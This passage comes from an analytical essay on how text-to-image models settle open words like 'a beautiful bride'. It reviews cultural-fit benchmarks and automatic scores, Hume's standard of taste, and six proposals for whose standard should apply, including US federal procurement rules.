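Raters found a problem with something stated in the prompt about 30 per cent of the time, and with something left unstated about 22 per cent of the time. In many of these failures, the model hadn't drawn what the user asked for, which is a more basic problem than a subtle cultural mistake. GPT-Image matched the prompts best, averaging 0.85 out of 1, followed by Imagen 3 with 0.79, Stable Diffusion with 0.66 and FLUX with 0.63. The makers of GPT-Image and Imagen 3 have since released newer models.

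The type of complaint varied by country. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two-thirds of the comments were about something the prompt had stated. In Japan and Iran, only about a third were, and most comments were about missing rituals, clothes or surroundings. Nayak and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble meeting unstated expectations in Asia and the Middle East.

That is plausible, but the raters in each country saw only pictures of their own country. Raters in Asia tended to give lower scores, including for image quality, so some of the differences may come from stricter raters. Having people in all ten countries rate a few of the same pictures would have helped to separate the two explanations.

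A model can also rely on clichés for one country and produce pictures of another that could be from anywhere. Imagen's pictures of Asian countries formed distinct visual groups, but its pictures of the other countries did not. Raters in Europe and South America often struggled to find anything that identified their country. Across the four models, raters flagged between 10 and 16 per cent of pictures as stereotypical.

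These prompts usually named a country or a tradition. When a prompt names neither, the model also has to supply the setting. Nayak and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Basu, Babu and Pruthi among those that found models tend towards Western settings. Ghosh and Caliskan found a similar tendency in pictures of "a person" from the same year.

### How well automatic scores match the raters

Developers improving such pictures can't have three people rate every image, so they often use automatic scores. Nayak and colleagues compared several of these scores with their raters' judgements. Correlations between raters show how closely a score could be expected to match one person's judgement.

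| Comparison with a rater | Match to prompt | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| VIEScore | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.31 | 0.28 |

VIEScore uses GPT-4o to judge a picture and explain the score. UnifiedReward is a preference model built on a smaller image-reading model. The metrics' correlations with human ratings are low, but the best correlation for how well a picture matched its prompt was fairly close to the agreement between two people from the same country. Disagreement among the raters accounts for much of the metrics' apparent failure.

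The scores did much worse on image quality, where UnifiedReward reached only 0.17 and DeQA, a model designed specifically to judge image quality, was close to zero. VIEScore's explanations also poorly matched the raters' comments about what had bothered them. Language models rated the match at an average of 2.19 out of 5. Giving VIEScore the instructions that Nayak and colleagues had written for human raters raised this only to 2.37.

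The raters' overall scores correlated more strongly with how well the picture matched the prompt (0.68) than with image quality (0.45). Nayak and colleagues point out that appearance often matters more when people compare two pictures side by side, which is how developers usually collect preferences. HPSv2, which was trained on side-by-side choices, predicted the raters' overall scores relatively poorly. However, the raters had just answered detailed questions about how well the picture matched the prompt, so they may have given this more weight.

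In a small follow-up experiment, a language model expanded the 20 worst-scoring prompts from each country to mention missing objects, people and settings. The average VIEScore for FLUX's pictures rose from 7.3 to 8.4. However, people did not rate the new pictures, and VIEScore matches human ratings only loosely. Expanding prompts can also add clichés, as when a rewriter filled pictures of Australia with kangaroos.

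### Recognising when something is improper

To follow a local standard, a system needs to detect when a picture breaks it. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability in models that read images, which developers also use to write captions and judge generated pictures. The test contains 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries. In one Japanese pair, a guest gives a plate decorated with four koi in one picture and three in the other. Four is unlucky for a gift because the word sounds like "death", while three has no special meaning.

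The model receives each picture in a pair separately, with the name of the country, and classifies the behaviour as culturally meaningful, inappropriate or neutral. It gets credit for a pair only if both answers are right. The two pictures always have different labels, so a model that gives the same answer every time scores zero. Random guessing would get about one pair in nine right, or 11 per cent.

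The best of the 21 models, Gemini 3 Flash, got 25.3 per cent of the pairs right. Qwen2.5-VL 7B got 23.0 per cent and GPT-5.2 got 22.7 per cent. Most models were particularly bad at recognising inappropriate behaviour, which is probably what a user would most want them to catch.

Yerukola and colleagues then added a written description of each scene, and GPT-5.2's score rose to 37.8 per cent. When they removed the picture and kept only the description, the score rose again to 45.3 per cent. The models therefore have trouble seeing the relevant detail, and often don't know what it means. The descriptions may have made the task a little too easy, because they were used to generate or find the pictures and so point to the relevant detail.

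The researchers conclude that models do worst on countries in the Global South, but their breakdown by country is more mixed. Of the 21 models, 17 did worse on Kenya and India than overall, but 15 also did worse on the United States. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt were among the easiest countries. The United States had only 92 pairs, so its result is less certain than most.

Training Qwen3-VL 4B, a small model, on about 64,000 generated pictures with explanations raised its score from 14.9 to 27.7 per cent, above Gemini 3 Flash's score. The gains were largest in South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, but accuracy for Argentina fell by 11.5 points. The average score can therefore rise even when the model gets worse for a particular country.

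*NORMVIZ* doesn't test whether a model can recognize that the same act is proper in one country and improper in another, because each pair belongs to a single country. One could test this by showing the plate with four fish twice, once as a gift in Japan and once as a gift in Brazil. A model that called both inappropriate would have learned to associate the number four with inappropriate gifts, but not that this depends on the country.

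### Why a country is not a culture

Nayak and colleagues use countries to stand for cultures, as do Yerukola and colleagues, and both groups acknowledge that this is a simplification. Using countries makes raters easy to recruit, and people who grew up in the same country share many customs. But it leaves out differences of region, religion, class and age, as well as minorities and people who have moved abroad.

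An example from *CULTURALFRAMES* shows how prompts can omit differences within a country. According to the Cultural Atlas entry on Iran, most Iranians believe in Islam, many younger people have withdrawn from it because of its politicisation, and devout people often practise at home. The two sample prompts based on this entry describe an Iranian family praying together at home and an elderly Iranian man praying in a quiet mosque. Neither includes the young people who have withdrawn, so a model could satisfy both prompts and still give a narrow picture of Iran.

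The raters didn't share a single cultural view either. Their agreement on how well pictures matched the prompts was only 0.32 out of 1, which Nayak and colleagues attribute partly to their decision to recruit many different people in each country. Yerukola and colleagues instead kept only pairs on which most of their three raters agreed. They retained 3,272 of 8,456 candidates, with some of the rest excluded because the pictures were poor. Their test therefore covers customs that people in a country largely agree on, and is less informative about those they dispute.

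Even when two countries clearly differ, knowing a person's country may not help much to predict their judgement. Suppose 70 per cent of people in one country and 50 per cent in another find a certain living room elegant. With equal numbers from each, 60 per cent of the whole group find it elegant. The total variance in their answers is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the variance between the two countries is 0.1² = 0.01. Country therefore accounts for about 4 per cent of the variance, despite the 20-point gap.

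A developer who knew only the user's country would do best to show that living room to everyone in the first country, but this would still be the wrong choice for three people in ten. Country is a better guide to questions such as which side of the road cars drive on, where nearly everyone in a country gives the same answer. Words like "elegant" and "beautiful" are probably closer to the living room example, at least for faces, because so much of the disagreement is between individuals.

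## Whose standard should settle an open word

People in the same country often disagree about which faces are attractive, so knowing a user's country tells a developer little about which bride that user would call beautiful. A system given the prompt "a beautiful bride" still has to draw someone. At present, the people who wrote the captions, built the filters and rated the pictures largely determine what she looks like, though probably few of them were thinking about brides when they did that work.

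### The argument against hidden defaults

One can state the complaint about this arrangement as five premises and a conclusion:

1. "Beautiful" picks out nobody until someone supplies a standard.
2. When the user gives no standard, the system supplies one.
3. The user did not choose that standard.
4. The standard favours some people over others.
5. The system applies it to a very large number of requests.

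Therefore the default is objectionable, and the developer owes people a better one or a way to see and change it.

Guo and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues each defend parts of this argument, but it needs some repairs.

Judging what is "beautiful" requires a standard, but a single picture doesn't reveal one. A painter who paints one beautiful bride hasn't implied that other women are plain. A complaint about a model's standard only makes sense when the same look recurs across many pictures.

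The system's defaults also hardly count as a standard. GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly women for "someone" and almost none for "a human being", which looks more like an accident than the result of anyone's view about people. Guo and colleagues argue that demographic skews come mainly from the training data, whereas developers deliberately add aesthetic preferences through preference training. That would make developers more directly responsible for the aesthetic preferences. But the two are hard to separate, because raising a picture's preference score can also change the race and gender of the person in it. A company that has known about a skew for years and still releases the model has also made a choice.

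The third premise is the weakest as it stands. Leaving a detail open can be a way of delegating it, as when someone orders "a coffee" and is content not to choose the beans. But people can only delegate a decision if they know there is one, and they should be able to take it back. Many systems hide the rewritten prompt, and "a beautiful bride" rarely feels incomplete to the person typing it. Requests that go against a strong default also often fail. Guo and colleagues describe this as a loss of "resistibility", meaning the user's power to refuse the system's aesthetic defaults. They found that Nano Banana and GPT-Image can make both polished and deliberately ugly pictures, so the problem varies between systems.

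Any default will favour some users' taste over others'. Favouritism is more troubling if the pictures repeatedly leave out the same people, such as older, disabled or dark-skinned women. There is good evidence that defaults in general do this, but weaker evidence that the word "beautiful" adds to it, because the same prompt without the word often produces most of the skew.

Scale matters only if users have no alternatives. A wedding photographer who photographs only slim young brides does little harm when couples can hire someone with different taste. Users of image models have less choice, because many developers have relied on the same aesthetic predictor and a handful of preference models. All four systems that Dai and colleagues tested drew a white couple for an outdoor wedding.

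Guo and colleagues add that people may adapt to the system's taste, which they call "reversed alignment". A few of the artists in Dutoit and Caramiaux's study gave up their own idea for one that Stable Diffusion could draw, which is some evidence of this, though it doesn't show that their taste changed.

With these corrections, the argument supports the narrower conclusion that a default is objectionable when users can't easily see or override it, and when it repeatedly leaves out the same people. It doesn't establish which default a developer should choose. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably follow general preferences by default, provided it follows the user's explicit wishes when they differ.

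### Could one standard be correct?

If some people are better judges of beauty than others, developers could ask them. David Hume argues that such judges exist in his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Hume uses the story to show that some people can detect what others miss. For him, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good critics, who have sound sense, fine perception, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.

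Preference training partly resembles Hume's reliance on qualified judges, since the raters for HPSv3 and for Baidu first had to pass a test. But agreeing with a panel of artists, as HPSv3's raters did, shows only that a rater's judgments resemble theirs. Hume also put great weight on verdicts that last, such as the admiration for Homer in ancient Athens and in eighteenth-century Paris, and a dataset of recent clicks can't show whether a preference will last. The analogy is weaker still for people's looks. In Hume's story of the wine tasters, a key found at the bottom of the barrel proved them right, but no such evidence can show who is right about a bride's face.

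Hume allowed for exceptions. People of different temperaments, or from different ages and countries, may prefer different things without either side being at fault. Philosophers now call such cases "faultless disagreement". In a 2004 article with that title, Max Kölbel defined it as a situation in which one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake.

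This can seem impossible. If the bride is beautiful, the person who denies it is wrong, and if she isn't, the person who affirms it is wrong. There are three common ways out:

- **Each person means "beautiful by my standard".** Both can then be right, but they no longer contradict each other, so it is hard to explain why they argue.
- **Truth depends on the standpoint, as in Lasersohn's account of "tasty".** This keeps the disagreement, at the price of giving up a single truth about the matter.
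- **One of them is mistaken after all.** The disagreement only looks faultless because nobody can show who is wrong.

On the first two accounts, no default is correct for everyone. On the third, one might be, but a developer would need a way to recognise it. Whichever account is right, the developer has to defend a default on other grounds, such as fairness, convenience or the user's consent. There are six proposals for doing so.

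### Match the population

A developer could make the mix of brides a model draws match the mix of women who marry. The choice would then not depend on the developer's taste, and outsiders could check the result. The images would also include brides of 45 and brides with ordinary skin, whom filtering by a beauty score tends to remove.

The word "beautiful" causes the difficulty. By the rules of probability:

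group's share of beautiful brides = its share of all brides × (rate of beauty in the group / rate of beauty among all brides)

Marriage records show a group's share of brides, but no census records how many brides are beautiful, so the calculation still depends on raters' taste. If a group makes up 10 per cent of brides, and raters call 20 per cent of its brides beautiful compared with 40 per cent of all brides, its share of beautiful brides falls to 5 per cent.

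A defender can reply that the fraction should be 1 for every racial group, so that adding "beautiful" leaves the racial mix unchanged and the word effect on race is zero. This is a reasonable moral decision rather than a measurement, but it doesn't extend to everything the word describes. If "beautiful" changed nothing about the picture, typing it would serve no purpose. Guo and colleagues draw a similar distinction between demographic groups, where fairness research usually assumes there is a right mix, and aesthetic styles, where they see no right mix and would follow the user.

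The developer also has to choose which population the pictures should match, and a model that matches a country may not match the world. Even a perfect match would be hard for one user to notice. If a group makes up 10 per cent of brides and the system shows each user four pictures, about 66 per cent of users (0.9⁴) will see nobody from that group.

### Follow prevailing taste

Most people who type "a beautiful bride" want a picture they will like without having to answer questions about it. Using the majority's standard gives the most people what they want on the first try. It also suits pictures made for a broad audience, such as those on greetings cards.

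Guo and colleagues reply that developers shouldn't sacrifice a minority's experience to please the majority. This argument is weak when people in the minority can get what they want by adding three words, since they lose very little. It is much stronger when the extra words don't work, because the system is then overriding the user's request rather than guessing at what the user left unspecified.

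For their second argument, about the score, they borrow the term "value capture" from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. He uses it for cases where a simple number replaces a rich value in people's decisions, as when a person who wanted to be fit ends up chasing a step count. Similarly, a developer who wants beautiful pictures may end up with pictures that score well instead.

An average rating can hide differences in taste. Suppose half of all users give an ornate wedding dress 10 out of 10 and a plain one 2, and the other half do the reverse. Each dress averages 6. A mildly decorated dress that everyone gives a 7 would score higher than both, even though giving each user their preferred dress would raise the average to 10. LAION's predictor learned from such averages. According to Guo and colleagues, the team behind Flux Krea also objected that averaging people's tastes produces an unsatisfying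 compromise.

Guo and colleagues also tested HPSv3 on about 10,000 paintings. The paintings averaged 5.86, which would have put them tenth out of 12 on the HPSv3 leaderboard of August 2025, below most of the image generators. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so their subjects weren't hard to recognise. The ranking is rough because a score also depends on the caption. But a developer who treats the score as a measure of beauty in general would have to conclude that most of the generators make more beautiful images, on average, than these painters did.

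Taste also changes. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that we don't want AI systems to fully share our aesthetic values, though many researchers want them to share our moral ones. Helliwell also warned, in an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*Alice Helliwell*), that a system that gave us only what we already liked could deprive us of the next Van Gogh. Some artists already value the strange failures of AI pictures, such as extra fingers, because a human wouldn't make them.

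A system that copies our taste can also get it wrong. Helliwell gives the example of a system that infers from our fondness for landscapes that we like green. Some preference models have made a similar mistake by rewarding attractive faces when they were meant to rate picture quality.

This argument is stronger for artistic styles than for judgments of people's looks. A startling new style of wedding picture might enrich our taste, but a new way of ranking women by their looks probably wouldn't. Helliwell supports what the philosopher Martin Peterson calls moderate value alignment, the view that AI should share some human values but not follow every preference. In the interview, Helliwell said that alignment matters more when ethics is involved.

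### Follow the individual user

If much of taste is private, the obvious remedy is to learn what each user likes. Guo and colleagues favour this because they see image generators as creative tools, closer to Photoshop than to a finished product. People don't expect such a tool to supply its own standard for how a bride should look.

A system usually knows little about a new user. It may have a name, a language and a location, but guessing what the user wants from these can stereotype people. For example, a user with an Indian name may want a white dress rather than a red sari. Developers can avoid most of this stereotyping by relying on what users ask for and choose, not on who they seem to be.

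Even a user's choices are imperfect evidence of their values. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, questions the common assumption that people's preferences express their values. Someone may click on the thinnest bride every time and still wish that wedding pictures put less emphasis on thinness. If the system learns from the clicks, it will make that wish harder to act on. Helliwell compared a system that always serves our existing taste to a sycophantic chatbot.

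People other than the user also have an interest in the picture. Women who look like the bride may mind if the system sexualises her more than the user asked, and women who never appear in such pictures may mind being left out. Their claims are weak when a couple is planning a wedding in private and stronger when a magazine publishes the picture.

Zhi-Xuan and Carroll (2024) argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, which everyone with a stake should help negotiate, rather than the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. A system that helps a couple plan their wedding would then act like a sketch artist with a client, and one that supplies a magazine would act like a picture editor. But the same product often does both jobs, and the words "a beautiful bride" don't show which one the user has in mind.

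### Vary the standard

Taylor and colleagues think any single, universal score for beauty will be deeply flawed. They want developers to measure properties they can describe, such as photorealism, and state which ones a model favours. Different models could then openly serve different tastes. Their example is Tencent's Hunyuan-DiT, whose developers designed it to handle Chinese visual elements better.

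A single model could also use several standards. Asked for brides, it might draw one in a studio portrait, one laughing with her hair coming loose, one who is 60, and one in clothes from a tradition the user hadn't thought of. This is different from varying only the people, because four brides of four races who are all 25, slim and flawless still follow a single standard of beauty.

How well this works depends on how many pictures the user sees. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer look A and 40 per cent prefer look B, and users are satisfied if at least one picture shows the look they prefer.

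| What the system draws | Satisfied with one picture | Satisfied with four pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | 60% |
| A 98 per cent of the time | 60% | 63% |
| A 60 per cent of the time | 52% | 93% |
| Two of each | – | 100% |

Random variety pleases fewer people than always following the majority when a model returns one picture, but far more when it returns four. The case for variety is therefore strong for products that show a set of pictures and weaker for a chatbot that returns one. Variety is also wrong when the prompt has a factual answer, as Google found in 2024 when Gemini drew Black Nazi soldiers.

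Somebody still has to draw up the list of standards, and any set of four pictures will leave out most of the hundreds of wedding traditions. A defender can answer that even an incomplete list is better than one look repeated four times.

Companies may have little reason to try. Taylor and colleagues point out that a firm wants to call its model the best, and admitting that different models suit different tastes would undermine that claim. But their point is about how companies measure quality, and a product that showed four different brides could still sell well because more users would find one they liked.

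Taylor and colleagues also warn against assuming that more inclusion is always good for the people included. The web pictures that LAION's predictor rated highest came disproportionately from sites where independent artists and photographers share or sell their work, and those people may lose jobs to models trained on that work. They also worry that a filter that favours pictures of women could make it easier to generate sexual images of women without their consent, although they can't tell whether current commercial models use such a filter. A developer who wants more kinds of brides in the training data could address part of this concern by asking people's permission to use their pictures and paying them.

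### Ask the user or disclose the choice

The person who typed the prompt can often explain it. OpenAI wrote in a February 2025 summary of its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, that models should work to understand the user's goals, "clarify assumptions and uncertain details", and avoid steering users with an agenda. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the rules rank instructions from the company, developers who build on its models, and users, and cover instructions that leave details open. The company stresses guidance on such instructions for agents, which have to fill in details while limiting real-world side effects.

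These general principles don't determine what a bride should look like. One could read "avoid steering" as a reason to ask about her or to leave the model's default alone.

Asking about everything is impossible. If a picture leaves only ten features open and each has two options, there are already 1,024 combinations. A sensible rule is to ask when:

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

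Suppose a question takes five seconds to answer and a wrong picture wastes 30 seconds. The system should then ask whenever its guess would be wrong more than one time in six. For a picture of a bride, it may well be worth asking which wedding tradition the user has in mind. The colour of the flowers probably isn't worth asking about, because most users will accept whatever they get.

The rule counts only the user's time and gives no weight to people the default leaves out. A developer who followed it strictly would therefore never ask about skin colour if five in six users were content with the default.

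The way a question is asked can also influence the answer. A menu that lists "classic" first and "ethnic" last already favors one standard. Users may also not know what they want until they see it, as the study by Barve and colleagues suggested.

A system can avoid some of these problems by disclosing its assumptions. It draws a picture and adds a note such as "I assumed a white dress, a church and a bride in her twenties", with a way to change each item. A user who dislikes the picture can see what to change, and a journalist or researcher can collect the notes and find the pattern. But few people will read the note every time, and a system can list only the assumptions that its developers know how to detect. The notes are also of little use if the model ignores the user's corrections.

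### Let public authorities decide

If a few companies choose how millions of pictures look, they hold a kind of power that voters would normally expect to control. A public authority with that power would at least have to answer to the public. Guo and colleagues describe the exclusion of unconventional pictures as "pre-emptive governance", because it settles what people can make before anyone can object.

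But official standards of taste have a bad history. Taylor and colleagues cite the Degenerate Art Exhibition in Nazi Germany, which encouraged visitors to mock modern art. An official standard can also change after an election, and the new one may favor the winners.

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when users ask for facts and ideologically neutral. In it, he objects to diversity programmes in AI, which he defines to include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings.

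The order applies only to models that agencies buy, and says the government should hesitate to regulate others. It covers language models but not image generators as such. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's instructions for carrying out the order, tells agencies to apply the guidance to image tools "where practicable" when deciding which documents to request. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless the office extends them.

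It is unclear how the order applies to a prompt like "a beautiful bride". Its demand for truth doesn't settle which bride to show, because there is no fact about which bride the prompt means. A hidden instruction to vary the bride's race might count as manipulation, while a default learned from image captions and raters' judgments might pass as neutral, although people's choices shaped it just as much.

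But the order lets developers build in a judgement if the user's prompt calls for it or if the judgement is "readily accessible to the end user". They can also comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. Vought lets agencies request hidden instructions on how a model should respond when information is "subject to individual interpretation", a phrase that fits evaluative words well. On this point, the order's position is close to the argument for disclosure.

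Critics doubt that the checks will be strict. Hickok (2026) objected that the instructions let vendors evaluate themselves and put too little pressure on existing contracts. Microsoft, Nvidia and other technology companies complained about a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. Their objections covered its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

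The final version of the clause mostly dropped that phrase and the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments", Will (2026) reported in October in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now make reasonable efforts to ensure that a model answers factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using them at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

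The Pentagon kept the original wording. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that a memo of 20 October calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and gives staff sample contract language for enforcing the principles. Two parts of the same government described the requirement differently within a month, and neither defined when a picture of a bride would count as unsolicited ideological content.

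A public authority can be useful without deciding who is beautiful. It could require companies to show users how their prompts were rewritten, or to publish how often their models follow requests that go against a default. Such rules would leave taste to users and could survive a change of government more easily than an official standard of beauty.

### Six ways to draw a beautiful bride

Suppose a user in Chicago types "a beautiful bride" in English and gets four pictures. The user has previously asked for several pictures of Yoruba weddings in Nigeria. The table shows what each proposal would probably produce.

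| Proposal | What the user gets | Who settles the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Match the population | Brides of various ages and groups, most of them ordinary-looking | Whoever chose the population |
| Follow prevailing taste | Four slim young women in white dresses | The raters |
| Follow the individual user | Four brides in Yoruba wedding clothes | The user's past requests |
| Vary the standard | Four brides with different ages, styles and traditions | Whoever wrote the list |
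| Ask or disclose | A question about the tradition, or pictures with a list of assumptions | The user, within the options on offer |
| Let public authorities decide | Under the US order, whatever the company prefers, since this is a private user | The company |

These are predictions from how each proposal works, not test results.

Which proposal works best also depends on why the user wants the picture. If she is a Yoruba woman planning her own wedding, following her past requests works best. If she is a florist who made the earlier pictures for a client, following them produces four wrong pictures, which a single question would have prevented. If she would only consider a white dress, varying the standard makes most of the pictures useless to her.

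The six standards agree when the user is specific. None of them gives a reason to answer a request for "a beautiful bride of 60 in a red sari" with a woman of 25 in white. A developer can therefore make a model follow explicit requests before deciding whose taste should prevail, and doing so would also considerably weaken the argument against defaults.

For the open prompt, showing four distinct brides with a short list of assumptions would serve most of these users with little downside. The florist could pick one, and the system could save her choice for that project without treating it as a fact about her.

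The hard case is a product that shows only one picture. In the example with looks A and B, always drawing A satisfies 60 per cent of users, while drawing each look as often as people prefer it satisfies 52 per cent. The second policy lowers satisfaction by eight percentage points, but B appears in 40 per cent of pictures instead of none. Whether that is worth it depends on what else separates A from B. It probably is not if they are two styles of dress. But if they are two skin colours, the women who would otherwise never appear have a much stronger claim than the users who would have to ask for a second picture.
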